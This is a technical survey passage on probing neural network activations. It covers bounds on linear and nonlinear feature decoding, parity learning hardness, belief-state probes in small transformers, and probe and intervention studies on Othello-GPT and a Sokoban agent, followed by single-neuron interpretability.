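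An accurate probe does not by itself reveal the direction along which the network writes a feature, because the probe vector can point in a different direction. If a layer writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the probe vector (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly because its dot products with the two directions are 1 and 0. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which each probe vector is almost perpendicular to its feature's direction and all the features are still readable. This requires long vectors; if all vectors have a length close to 1, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

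Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a layer needs for m features, of which at most k are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. If the decoder may be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. The decoder considers every combination of feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the reading must be linear, the layer needs at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, and about k² log m suffice. For a million features with 20 active at once, using natural logarithms and dropping all constant factors, the formulas give:

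| Decoder | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | about 220 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) · log(m/k) | about 1,400 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | about 5,500 |

Whether features are read linearly or nonlinearly, their number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Linear reading needs more dimensions, and the number it needs grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once.

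The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice uses random directions. Each feature gets a direction whose d entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random. The dot product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so its size exceeds a small number μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of features, so once d is about 4 ln(m)/μ², some choice of directions keeps the size of every pair's dot product below μ. Each feature's direction also serves as its probe vector. At most k active features interfere with any reading, and each adds less than μ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the total interference below ε, which makes d of order k² log m / ε².

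The lower bound must hold for every choice of directions and probe vectors. Garg and colleagues arrange the dot products bᵢ·aⱼ in an m × m table. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the table has rank at most d because the vectors have only d entries. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that interfering pairs are so common that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with its probe. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. If those k features are on and the feature itself is off, its reading should be close to 0, but the error is more than k · ε/k = ε.

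Adding a threshold or a ReLU after the weighted sum does not change the lower bound for yes-or-no features. The ReLU helped a great deal in the case h = f₁ − f₂ because it removed the negative reading that appears when only the other feature is active. It does not help when k features all push a reading upward.

A threshold can also separate the two values of a feature by a margin too small to be useful. Hänni and colleagues prove that a threshold can perfectly separate the values of each of two features even when no single further layer can make their AND separable. If linear readings of both features come within a small ε of the true values, two neurons are enough to make the AND readable.

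### Every combination, or most of them

The bounds for linear reading are worst-case bounds. The probes must work for every possible set of k active features, including sets that never occur in practice, and the lower-bound proof depends on finding one particularly bad set. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops this requirement. Vompa fixes one set of active features in advance, draws all the directions at random, and asks that every reading be accurate with high probability. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so that their sum typically grows with √k instead of k. As a result, about k log m dimensions suffice. If there is no other noise, the exact condition is

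d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million features with 20 active, an error of up to 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, this gives about 3,060 dimensions. With the constants put back in, the random construction that covers every set needs about 88,000 for the same error. The large difference also shows how little the figures in the table say about the width that an actual network would need.

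Vompa's guarantee assumes that the features' directions are random and unrelated to which features are active. Training might arrange the directions better or worse than chance, and Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative. The guarantee also allows some sets of features to fail in any given layer, so it is of little use if the inputs of interest activate one of those sets.

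In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test probes on combinations of features that were absent from training. In their simplest example, feature 1 always appears with feature 2 during training. A linear probe for feature 1 can then score well by partly relying on feature 2, but it fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead. In larger simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes were right about 83 percent of the time on new combinations. Sparse coding, which explains each activation vector separately as a sum of a few directions, reached 92 percent when it had to learn the directions from data and about 97 percent when it was given the true ones. With thousands of features, sparse coding no longer learned the directions well and was less accurate than the linear probes.

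The difference almost vanished on a real language model. Across eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6 percent and sparse coding 95.8 percent. These tasks do not withhold any combinations of features, so they don't test how the probes would do on new ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also calculate that with 100 of a million features active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They note that a typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between the two. That comparison is only suggestive, because both figures leave out the constant factors.

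### Decoders that exist but are hard to find

A researcher can use a good decoder only if the training method can find it. The standard example is parity, which extends XOR to more bits. Suppose a layer has n activations, each 0 or 1, and the feature is 1 when an odd number of the activations in some subset S are 1. A network would split one bit across many activations this way. A small decoder exists for this feature. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that a network with |S| + 1 ReLU units, where |S| is the size of the subset, computes the parity exactly. It adds up the activations in S and uses the units to build a zigzag function that alternates between 0 and 1 as the total rises.

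The hard part is finding S from labelled examples. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ by a single activation. A guess that is almost right therefore scores no better than one that is completely wrong, and a learner that improves its guess step by step cannot tell whether it is close. Gradient descent learns this way, using averages over many examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any method that uses only such averages needs either exponentially many of them or exponentially precise ones to learn arbitrary parities.

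That result leaves open whether some particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, might be easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir prove that this is hard too, at least for networks with one hidden layer, standard random starting weights and gradient descent with a little added noise. For large subsets, the gradients are so small that the weights move almost as they would from noise alone, so meaningful improvement takes exponentially many steps. Learning parities can be hard even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped model that can represent parity with n − 1 small XOR units and has none of the usual problematic spurious minima, yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a reasonable number of steps.

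Other algorithms find S easily. In each example, the activations in S add up to the label modulo 2, and solving about n of these equations identifies S. But this works only if the data contain no errors. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that with even a little noise, the number of steps must grow as a power of n whose exponent is proportional to the size of S.

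A probe can still learn the parity of a small subset of activations. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a variant of gradient descent learns the parity of k bits out of n from roughly n^(k−1) examples. With 100 activations, a subset of three requires about 10,000 examples and a subset of ten about 10¹⁸, although about 44 bits are enough to specify which ten activations matter. A two-layer probe could therefore fail to find a ten-way parity however long a researcher trained it.

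Networks probably do not store many features this way. Like probes, they learn by gradient descent, so a later layer would have the same trouble learning to read a large parity. The example matters mainly because it shows that a powerful trained probe can fail to find information that is present.

### Interpreting a low linear score

If a linear probe had enough training examples and still did no better than guessing, then no weighted sum of the observed activations is a useful estimate of the feature on those inputs. This makes it unlikely that a neuron in the next layer reads the feature directly from the same activations. But the network may still use the feature, because several layers together can compute things that one weighted sum cannot. Vompa points out that transformers can do the kind of step-by-step nonlinear decoding that sparse features require. It is unknown how much language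 models do this.

Dalton's probes for the result digits show how a probe can score low because of the form the information takes. Suppose a column has no incoming carry, and a layer has only retained the column's two digits, with each digit adding its own part to the activations. The sums 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both have the result digit 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 have the result digit 5. A linear probe chooses between "0" and "5" by the difference between two weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. This difference would have to be positive for the first two cases and negative for the other two, which is impossible for the same reason as in XOR. A linear probe can still read the carry perfectly from the same two digits.

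A simple probe could therefore score well on the carry and poorly on the result digit even if the layer had computed nothing, so Dalton's similar results do not show that Olmo computes its carries before its digits. A two-layer probe might well read the digits from the same activations, but it could do so by adding the numbers itself.

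## Experiments on small networks whose hidden states are known

Dalton's low scores for the result digits are hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows which intermediate quantities Olmo computes. There is less uncertainty with a small network trained on artificial data, because the researcher can calculate the true value of a proposed feature for every input, and theory sometimes implies that an accurate network must compute that feature. The best-known experiments of this type probe for an ideal predictor's beliefs about a hidden state, the board position in Othello, and the planned moves of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles.

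### An ideal predictor's beliefs

A hidden Markov process generates tokens while moving among a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. To predict future tokens as well as possible, the observer has to keep a belief, which is the probability that the process is in each state, and update it after every token.

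Write the belief as a row of probabilities η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes, then looked for the beliefs in the activations. Their process Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Before the first token, all three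 states are equally likely. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes it to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), whereas a B changes it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern so intricate that a network is unlikely to match it by accident.

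The transformer had four layers and 64 activations in the residual stream at each position. Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream after the last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations to the three probabilities. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data did about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predicted points all fell at the centre of the triangle. The error fell during training, so the match did not come from the network's design alone.

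In Mess3, though, the final layer of a network that predicts well almost certainly contains the belief. The probabilities above imply that the chance of seeing a token next is 0.114 + 0.659b, where b is the believed probability of the state that favours that token. The correct next-token probabilities therefore determine b, and the network has to produce those probabilities from its final layer. A linear probe might still fail to read the belief there, because the output step takes weighted sums of the activations to get the logarithms of the probabilities. The experiment is therefore informative mainly because it shows that the belief is present in a form that a linear probe can read. The regression also worked at individual earlier layers.

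### Beliefs that no single layer holds

Another process, RRXOR, is a harder test. It emits two random bits and then their XOR, and starts over. It has five hidden states: one at the start of a triple, two after the first bit (one for each value), and two after the second bit (one for each value of the XOR). The observer has to infer from the bits where the triples begin, which leads to 36 distinct beliefs.

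In RRXOR, different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same correct next-token probabilities. Suppose the observer knows that the next bit will be the second of a triple. That bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, so the prediction is fifty-fifty in both cases. But the first bit does affect the prediction of the third. If the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 when the first was 0, and 0 when the first was 1.

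A transformer has to keep such distinctions somewhere, but it doesn't have to keep them in its final layer's output. That output is used only for the prediction at its own position. Attention at later positions reads the vectors that enter each layer, so it can retrieve the first bit from earlier layers even if the last layer has dropped it.

Shai and colleagues found that linear regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, but it succeeded when they joined the vectors from all layers at a position into one long vector. The distances between pairs of beliefs as read from the network agreed closely with the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), and much less well with the distances between the corresponding next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about the future beyond the next token.

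This resembles the split bit, whose two halves are useless on their own, but the evidence here is weaker. The single-layer regressions were all linear, so a small nonlinear probe might have read the belief from one layer. The joined vector also gives the regression several times as many weights to fit, and Shai and colleagues describe cross-validation only for Mess3. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly although its beliefs are not linearly readable, so accurate prediction does not require a linear form.

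### Steering with a belief probe

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results show that the beliefs can be read from the activations but not that the network uses them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same trained Mess3 network uses them. They moved the activations along a probe's directions towards a chosen belief and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief implies.

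They compared ordinary least squares, which Shai and colleagues had used, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search, which trains its directions directly on the results of interventions, regardless of readability.

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after intervention | Variance of the activations along the directions | Angle to the reference |
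|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The least-squares probe read the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its directions had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues explain this by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions. Along each one, the weight that regression assigns is

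w = covariance with the feature / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of inputs and least squares has λ = 0. As a made-up example, take a direction with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 5, and a faint one with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.1 and 10, so the faint direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.098 and 0.01.

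Testing the probes on new inputs, the usual check for an unreliable probe, would not have exposed the problem. Emneby and colleagues fitted their probes to every sequence of up to eight tokens, so there was no sampling error, and the faint directions did help to predict the belief. The ridge probe has an advantage in this comparison because they picked the penalty that gave the best intervention results. They intervened just before the output step, so their experiment shows how the network turns a belief into a prediction, but not whether it uses one belief to compute the next.

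### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs several squares away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some computation.

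Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one token naming a square, and never received the board or the rules. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

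A short program can compute the true board after any list of moves, which gives a label for each of the 64 squares: black, white or empty. Li and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each layer. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units were wrong on 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer of the trained network, against 26.2 percent at the same layer of the untrained one. The untrained network's score shows that these probes could not compute the board from whatever traces of the moves a random network preserves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

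*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned that conclusion by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. In the same network, linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified about 91 percent of squares in early layers and up to 99.6 percent in later ones. Linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75 percent accuracy.

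The two sets of labels contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then m × t. This product is XOR written with different numbers, so a linear probe may read m and t separately but still fail to read the colour. While a disc stays black, its m changes sign with every move, so over a whole game m gives a linear probe almost no information about the colour.

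The linear probes' score fits this account. On average over a game, about 53 percent of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on about 76 percent of squares, close to what the linear probes achieved. Nanda suggests in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the nonlinear probes had probably learned to read m and t and combine them.

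Nanda also found that a linear probe for the original label, colour, becomes nearly perfect when it is trained and tested only on positions with black to move, or only on those with white to move. Within either group t is constant, so each colour always belongs to the same side, either the player to move or the opponent. A probe trained on one group even works fairly well on the other if one swaps its answers for black and white.

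The network plausibly learned ownership because it then needs only one set of rules for legal moves, whereas tracking colour would require two. If every disc changed colour, black's legal moves would become white's. This is easy to see in hindsight, but Li and colleagues labelled the discs by colour, as a person looking at the board would. Nanda and colleagues describe the general danger as projecting one's preconceptions onto a model.

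### Editing the board

Both groups tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that their probes decode. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified it as holding a disc of the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the board with that disc flipped. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 with the original activations and 0.12 with the adjusted ones.

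They repeated the test with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen these positions in training, so a memorised link between familiar activations and familiar moves would not explain its answers.

With linear probes, the edit is much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. In both studies, a successful edit generally had to cover several layers. An edit at a single layer leaves traces of the original board that later layers can use, and Li and colleagues observed the next layer partly restoring the original disc.

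These edits are strong evidence that the network uses the board, but they do not show whether it represents discs by colour or by ownership. At any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours", or "yours" into "mine". The nonlinear colour probe could therefore steer the network almost as well as the linear ownership probe. The evidence for ownership is that a much simpler probe can read it.

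The network also does not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the first fully correct board. Editing the board representation still worked at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT may combine several mechanisms, some of which need only part of the board when few squares are empty.

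Linear probes also accurately detected which discs the latest move had flipped, a feature that a player following the rules would compute on the way to the new board. Subtracting the feature's direction for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. A transformer with eight layers cannot carry out sixty updates one after another, so the network cannot be updating the board move by move, using each set of flips in turn. Finding the feature therefore does not show how the network computes the board.

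### Later work on Othello-GPT

The ownership result has held up across different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to games with altered rules, though the probes did somewhat worse on networks trained on several games at once. Some of the accuracy in early layers may reflect only who placed each disc. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recomputed the scores against a baseline that ignores flips.

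Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided probes because a probe can exploit accidental correlations and does not show how the board's squares relate to one another. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were highly similar, which suggests that the models learned much the same structure. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the rate was about 3 to 6 percent when they had to produce two moves in a row.

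The linear probes for the board use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built these directions from one short vector per square, one per state, and a shared rule for combining them. Their probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and edits based on it left almost no errors. A list of separate directions can therefore describe a representation accurately without showing how its parts are related.

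In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the tree explained more than 70 percent of the variance. Under one such rule, a neuron becomes active when a certain square is empty, its diagonal neighbour holds an opponent's disc, and the next disc along is the player's own. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons tied to one such pattern. Outside the middle of the board, this lowered the probability of the move by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The effect was larger for the matching pattern but incomplete, so other parts of the network must contribute.

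*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took models that nearly always made legal moves and trained them further on small datasets for new tasks. A model that generalised from the board should give similar answers for move sequences that lead to the same board, but these models did not. A network can therefore use a board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else.

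### Planned moves in Sokoban

A plan concerns the future, unlike beliefs and boards, which describe what has already happened. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without any built-in component for simulating future moves. In Sokoban, the agent moves around a grid and has to push boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

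The hypothesis was that the agent plans with two features for each square of the board. The agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each feature has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from the agent's behaviour, so researchers can assign them only after watching it play the level to the end.

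The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each of which performs three rounds of computation per move. Every layer keeps 32 activations for each square of the 8 × 8 board. This layout allowed Bush and colleagues to test where the network represents features of a square. A 1×1 probe read only that square's 32 activations, while a 3×3 probe also read those of the eight surrounding squares, for a total of 288.

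They scored the probes by F1 instead of plain accuracy because "never" is the right answer for most squares. The F1 for a value is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that value and wrongly assigns it to few others. They averaged F1 over the five values. The 3×3 probes scored only slightly higher than the 1×1 probes, which suggests that the agent keeps its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

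That inference needs a control, since the neighbours might contain no useful information. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same two kinds of probe on the raw observation, which records what is on each square. Here the larger patch helped a great deal, so neighbouring squares do contain relevant information. Both baseline probes still scored far below the probes on the agent's activations. A linear probe that sees part of the board cannot compute the agent's future moves, so the agent must have done most of that computation itself. A more powerful decoder with access to the whole board might still be able to predict the moves.

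When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions steadily improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one. During training, the features became readable at about the time the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

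To test whether the agent follows these plans, they designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates in percent:

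| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in several cases, and their success varied widely between vectors. The probe vectors did better at every layer, most clearly at the last. Their advantage for the box's route was modest at the first layer, even though the probes decoded the features almost equally well at all three layers. Probe scores therefore did not reliably predict where an intervention would work best.

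*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a closely related network and found that reading its plan hardly requires a probe. A channel is one of the 32 activations, taken across all squares. Many channels stand for one direction of movement and become active along the path that the agent or a box will take. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the channels by hand and then erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing 37 others lowered it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

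Changing these channels directly also steered the agent better than using probe directions did. For the agent's own movement, the success rate was 53 percent with the channels and 21 percent with the probe directions. For the boxes, the rates were closer, at 86 and 83 percent.

Their work also shows that the labels can miss part of what the network represents. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network stores the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it to the short-term channels once the first box has passed. A label that records only the next push omits the later one. The yes-or-no label for the carry had the same fault in the adders that Quirke and colleagues studied, where the network distinguished three cases.

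### Choosing the activations and the label

The three experiments needed different observation sets. One layer was enough for Mess3 and Othello, and the activations at a single square were enough for Sokoban, but RRXOR required all layers together. A researcher who studied only Sokoban might conclude that small observation sets are best and so miss the beliefs in RRXOR.

The comparison of patch sizes suggests a more general method, which is to enlarge the observation set for both the trained network and a baseline, and compare how much the probe's score rises. For RRXOR, one could concatenate the activations from the layers of an untrained network. If the score rose as much as it did for the trained network, the probe's extra weights would be a more likely explanation than a belief spread across layers.

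The right layer also depends on the purpose. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in Othello-GPT, reads the residual stream after layer 5 because probe accuracy is high there. This is a sensible choice for monitoring the board, but experiments on both Othello and Sokoban show that probe accuracy alone is not enough to choose a layer for an intervention.

Each kind of label has a weakness. The belief labels for Mess3 and RRXOR come from an ideal predictor, so where the network predicts imperfectly, a mismatch may be the network's error rather than the probe's. The Othello labels come from the rules, which don't determine whether to describe a disc by its colour or its owner. The Sokoban labels come from the agent's later actions, so they include its mistakes. However, a probe can predict those actions from activations that are only correlated with a plan, which makes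 the interventions more important.

If a linear probe fails, it is therefore worth trying other labels and other subsets of the inputs before concluding that the network uses a nonlinear code. One easy test is to split the inputs into two groups, as Nanda did by whose turn it was. If a linear probe can read the feature within each group but not across both, a second feature probably reverses the sign of the first.

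### What small networks cannot show about large ones

These experiments show that networks can learn intermediate quantities that nobody put into their training data, and that probes can find them. The experiments don't show how often large language models learn such quantities.

One difference between Othello-GPT and language models is that Othello-GPT has more room for its features. It has 512 dimensions, and two numbers per square are enough to distinguish the three possible states, so 128 dimensions would cover all 64 squares. Every board feature could therefore have its own direction, with little interference. Nanda adds that Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than its task requires, whereas language models always have too few.

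The number of possible hidden states also limits what a network can represent. The processes that Shai and colleagues studied have at most five hidden states. A full belief needs one probability for each possible state, and the 64 squares of an Othello board, with three states each, have about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations. No residual stream has that many dimensions. Othello-GPT needs far fewer dimensions because the moves determine the board, so it has no uncertainty to represent, and because it can store the squares separately. Shai and colleagues expect that networks trained on language must compress their beliefs in some way, but their experiments do not show which distinctions the compressed beliefs would keep.

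Labels are also harder to obtain for language models, because no program can compute exactly most of what they might represent. Even in Othello, where a program can compute the board exactly, the first choice of label was misleading. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests an intermediate case, using text generated under the control of a hidden variable with eight states, so the ideal beliefs about the state can still be computed. A linear probe could read these beliefs from a model trained on the text, but not from one of the control models, where it still guessed the current state better than chance.

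Evidence from pretrained language models is more mixed. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched these models for groups of features arranged like a triangle of beliefs, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This shape can also arise when each feature covers a different range of contexts. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested pretrained models on sequences from hidden Markov processes. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, a linear probe recovered the ideal belief with a high R². Interventions failed entirely, even when they replaced the whole residual-stream vector instead of moving it along the probe's directions. Finding a linearly readable belief in a large model therefore does not justify interpreting it as in Mess3, even though the probe and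 the label are of the same kind.

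## Which neurons, layers and positions to observe

A language model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream produces about 2.6 million residual-stream activations for a 20-token prompt, not counting the neurons inside its layers. If a researcher reads too few of them, the probe may miss part of the feature, but reading too many gives the probe more ways to score well for the wrong reason. Theory rarely settles the choice, so researchers try different neurons, layers and positions and compare how well the probes do.

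### Probing a few neurons at a time

A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most k neurons. The researcher trains one with k = 1, then trains others with larger k, and measures how the accuracy on new inputs rises.

Suppose 16 neurons each carry a faint trace of a yes-or-no feature that is true half the time. Each neuron's activation is on average one standard deviation higher when the feature is present, and the neurons' noise is independent. Adding up k of them makes the signal k times larger but the noise only √k times larger, so the best probe's accuracy is Φ(√k / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Compare this with a network in which one neuron separates the two cases by four standard deviations and the others carry nothing:

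| Neurons allowed (k) | Feature spread over 16 neurons | Feature in one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 98% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% |
| 9 | 93% | 98% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% |

A probe that reads all 16 neurons cannot distinguish these networks, but the sparse probes can.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used this method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) to look for more than 100 features in seven language models, and found both patterns. In early layers, many features depended on small combinations of neurons that also served other features. Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context.

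A probe can reach high accuracy at k = 1 even when other neurons also represent the feature. If ten neurons carry the same signal, the probe can use any one of them, and erasing that one would leave the other nine. A slow rise in accuracy as k increases is also ambiguous, because the feature may be spread across many neurons or the search may have missed the right ones. There are about 11 billion sets of three among 4,096 neurons, so researchers usually rank neurons by how well each predicts the feature alone and keep the top few. This would miss neurons that are informative only in combination.

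The search also finds neurons that perform well only by chance. If 4,096 neurons contain no information about a feature, the best of them will still classify about 68 of 100 balanced examples correctly. The chosen neurons therefore need to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose them.

### What single neurons represent

For years most researchers believed that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make small values of k too small to work for most features. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the evidence that persuaded them. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model for clarity, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable,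 even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this evidence. A neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending from one feature to related ones. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single job.

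In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. With the description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. Tigges and colleagues still count some neurons as truly mixed, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

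A neuron that is easy to understand can still be a poor probe, because it can respond to unrelated topics while contributing a single concept. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is a single concept, but a probe that used only this neuron to detect text about the Bible would raise false alarms on text about password cracking.

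Each neuron could also have a single job that it shares with many other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though the neurons need no labels.

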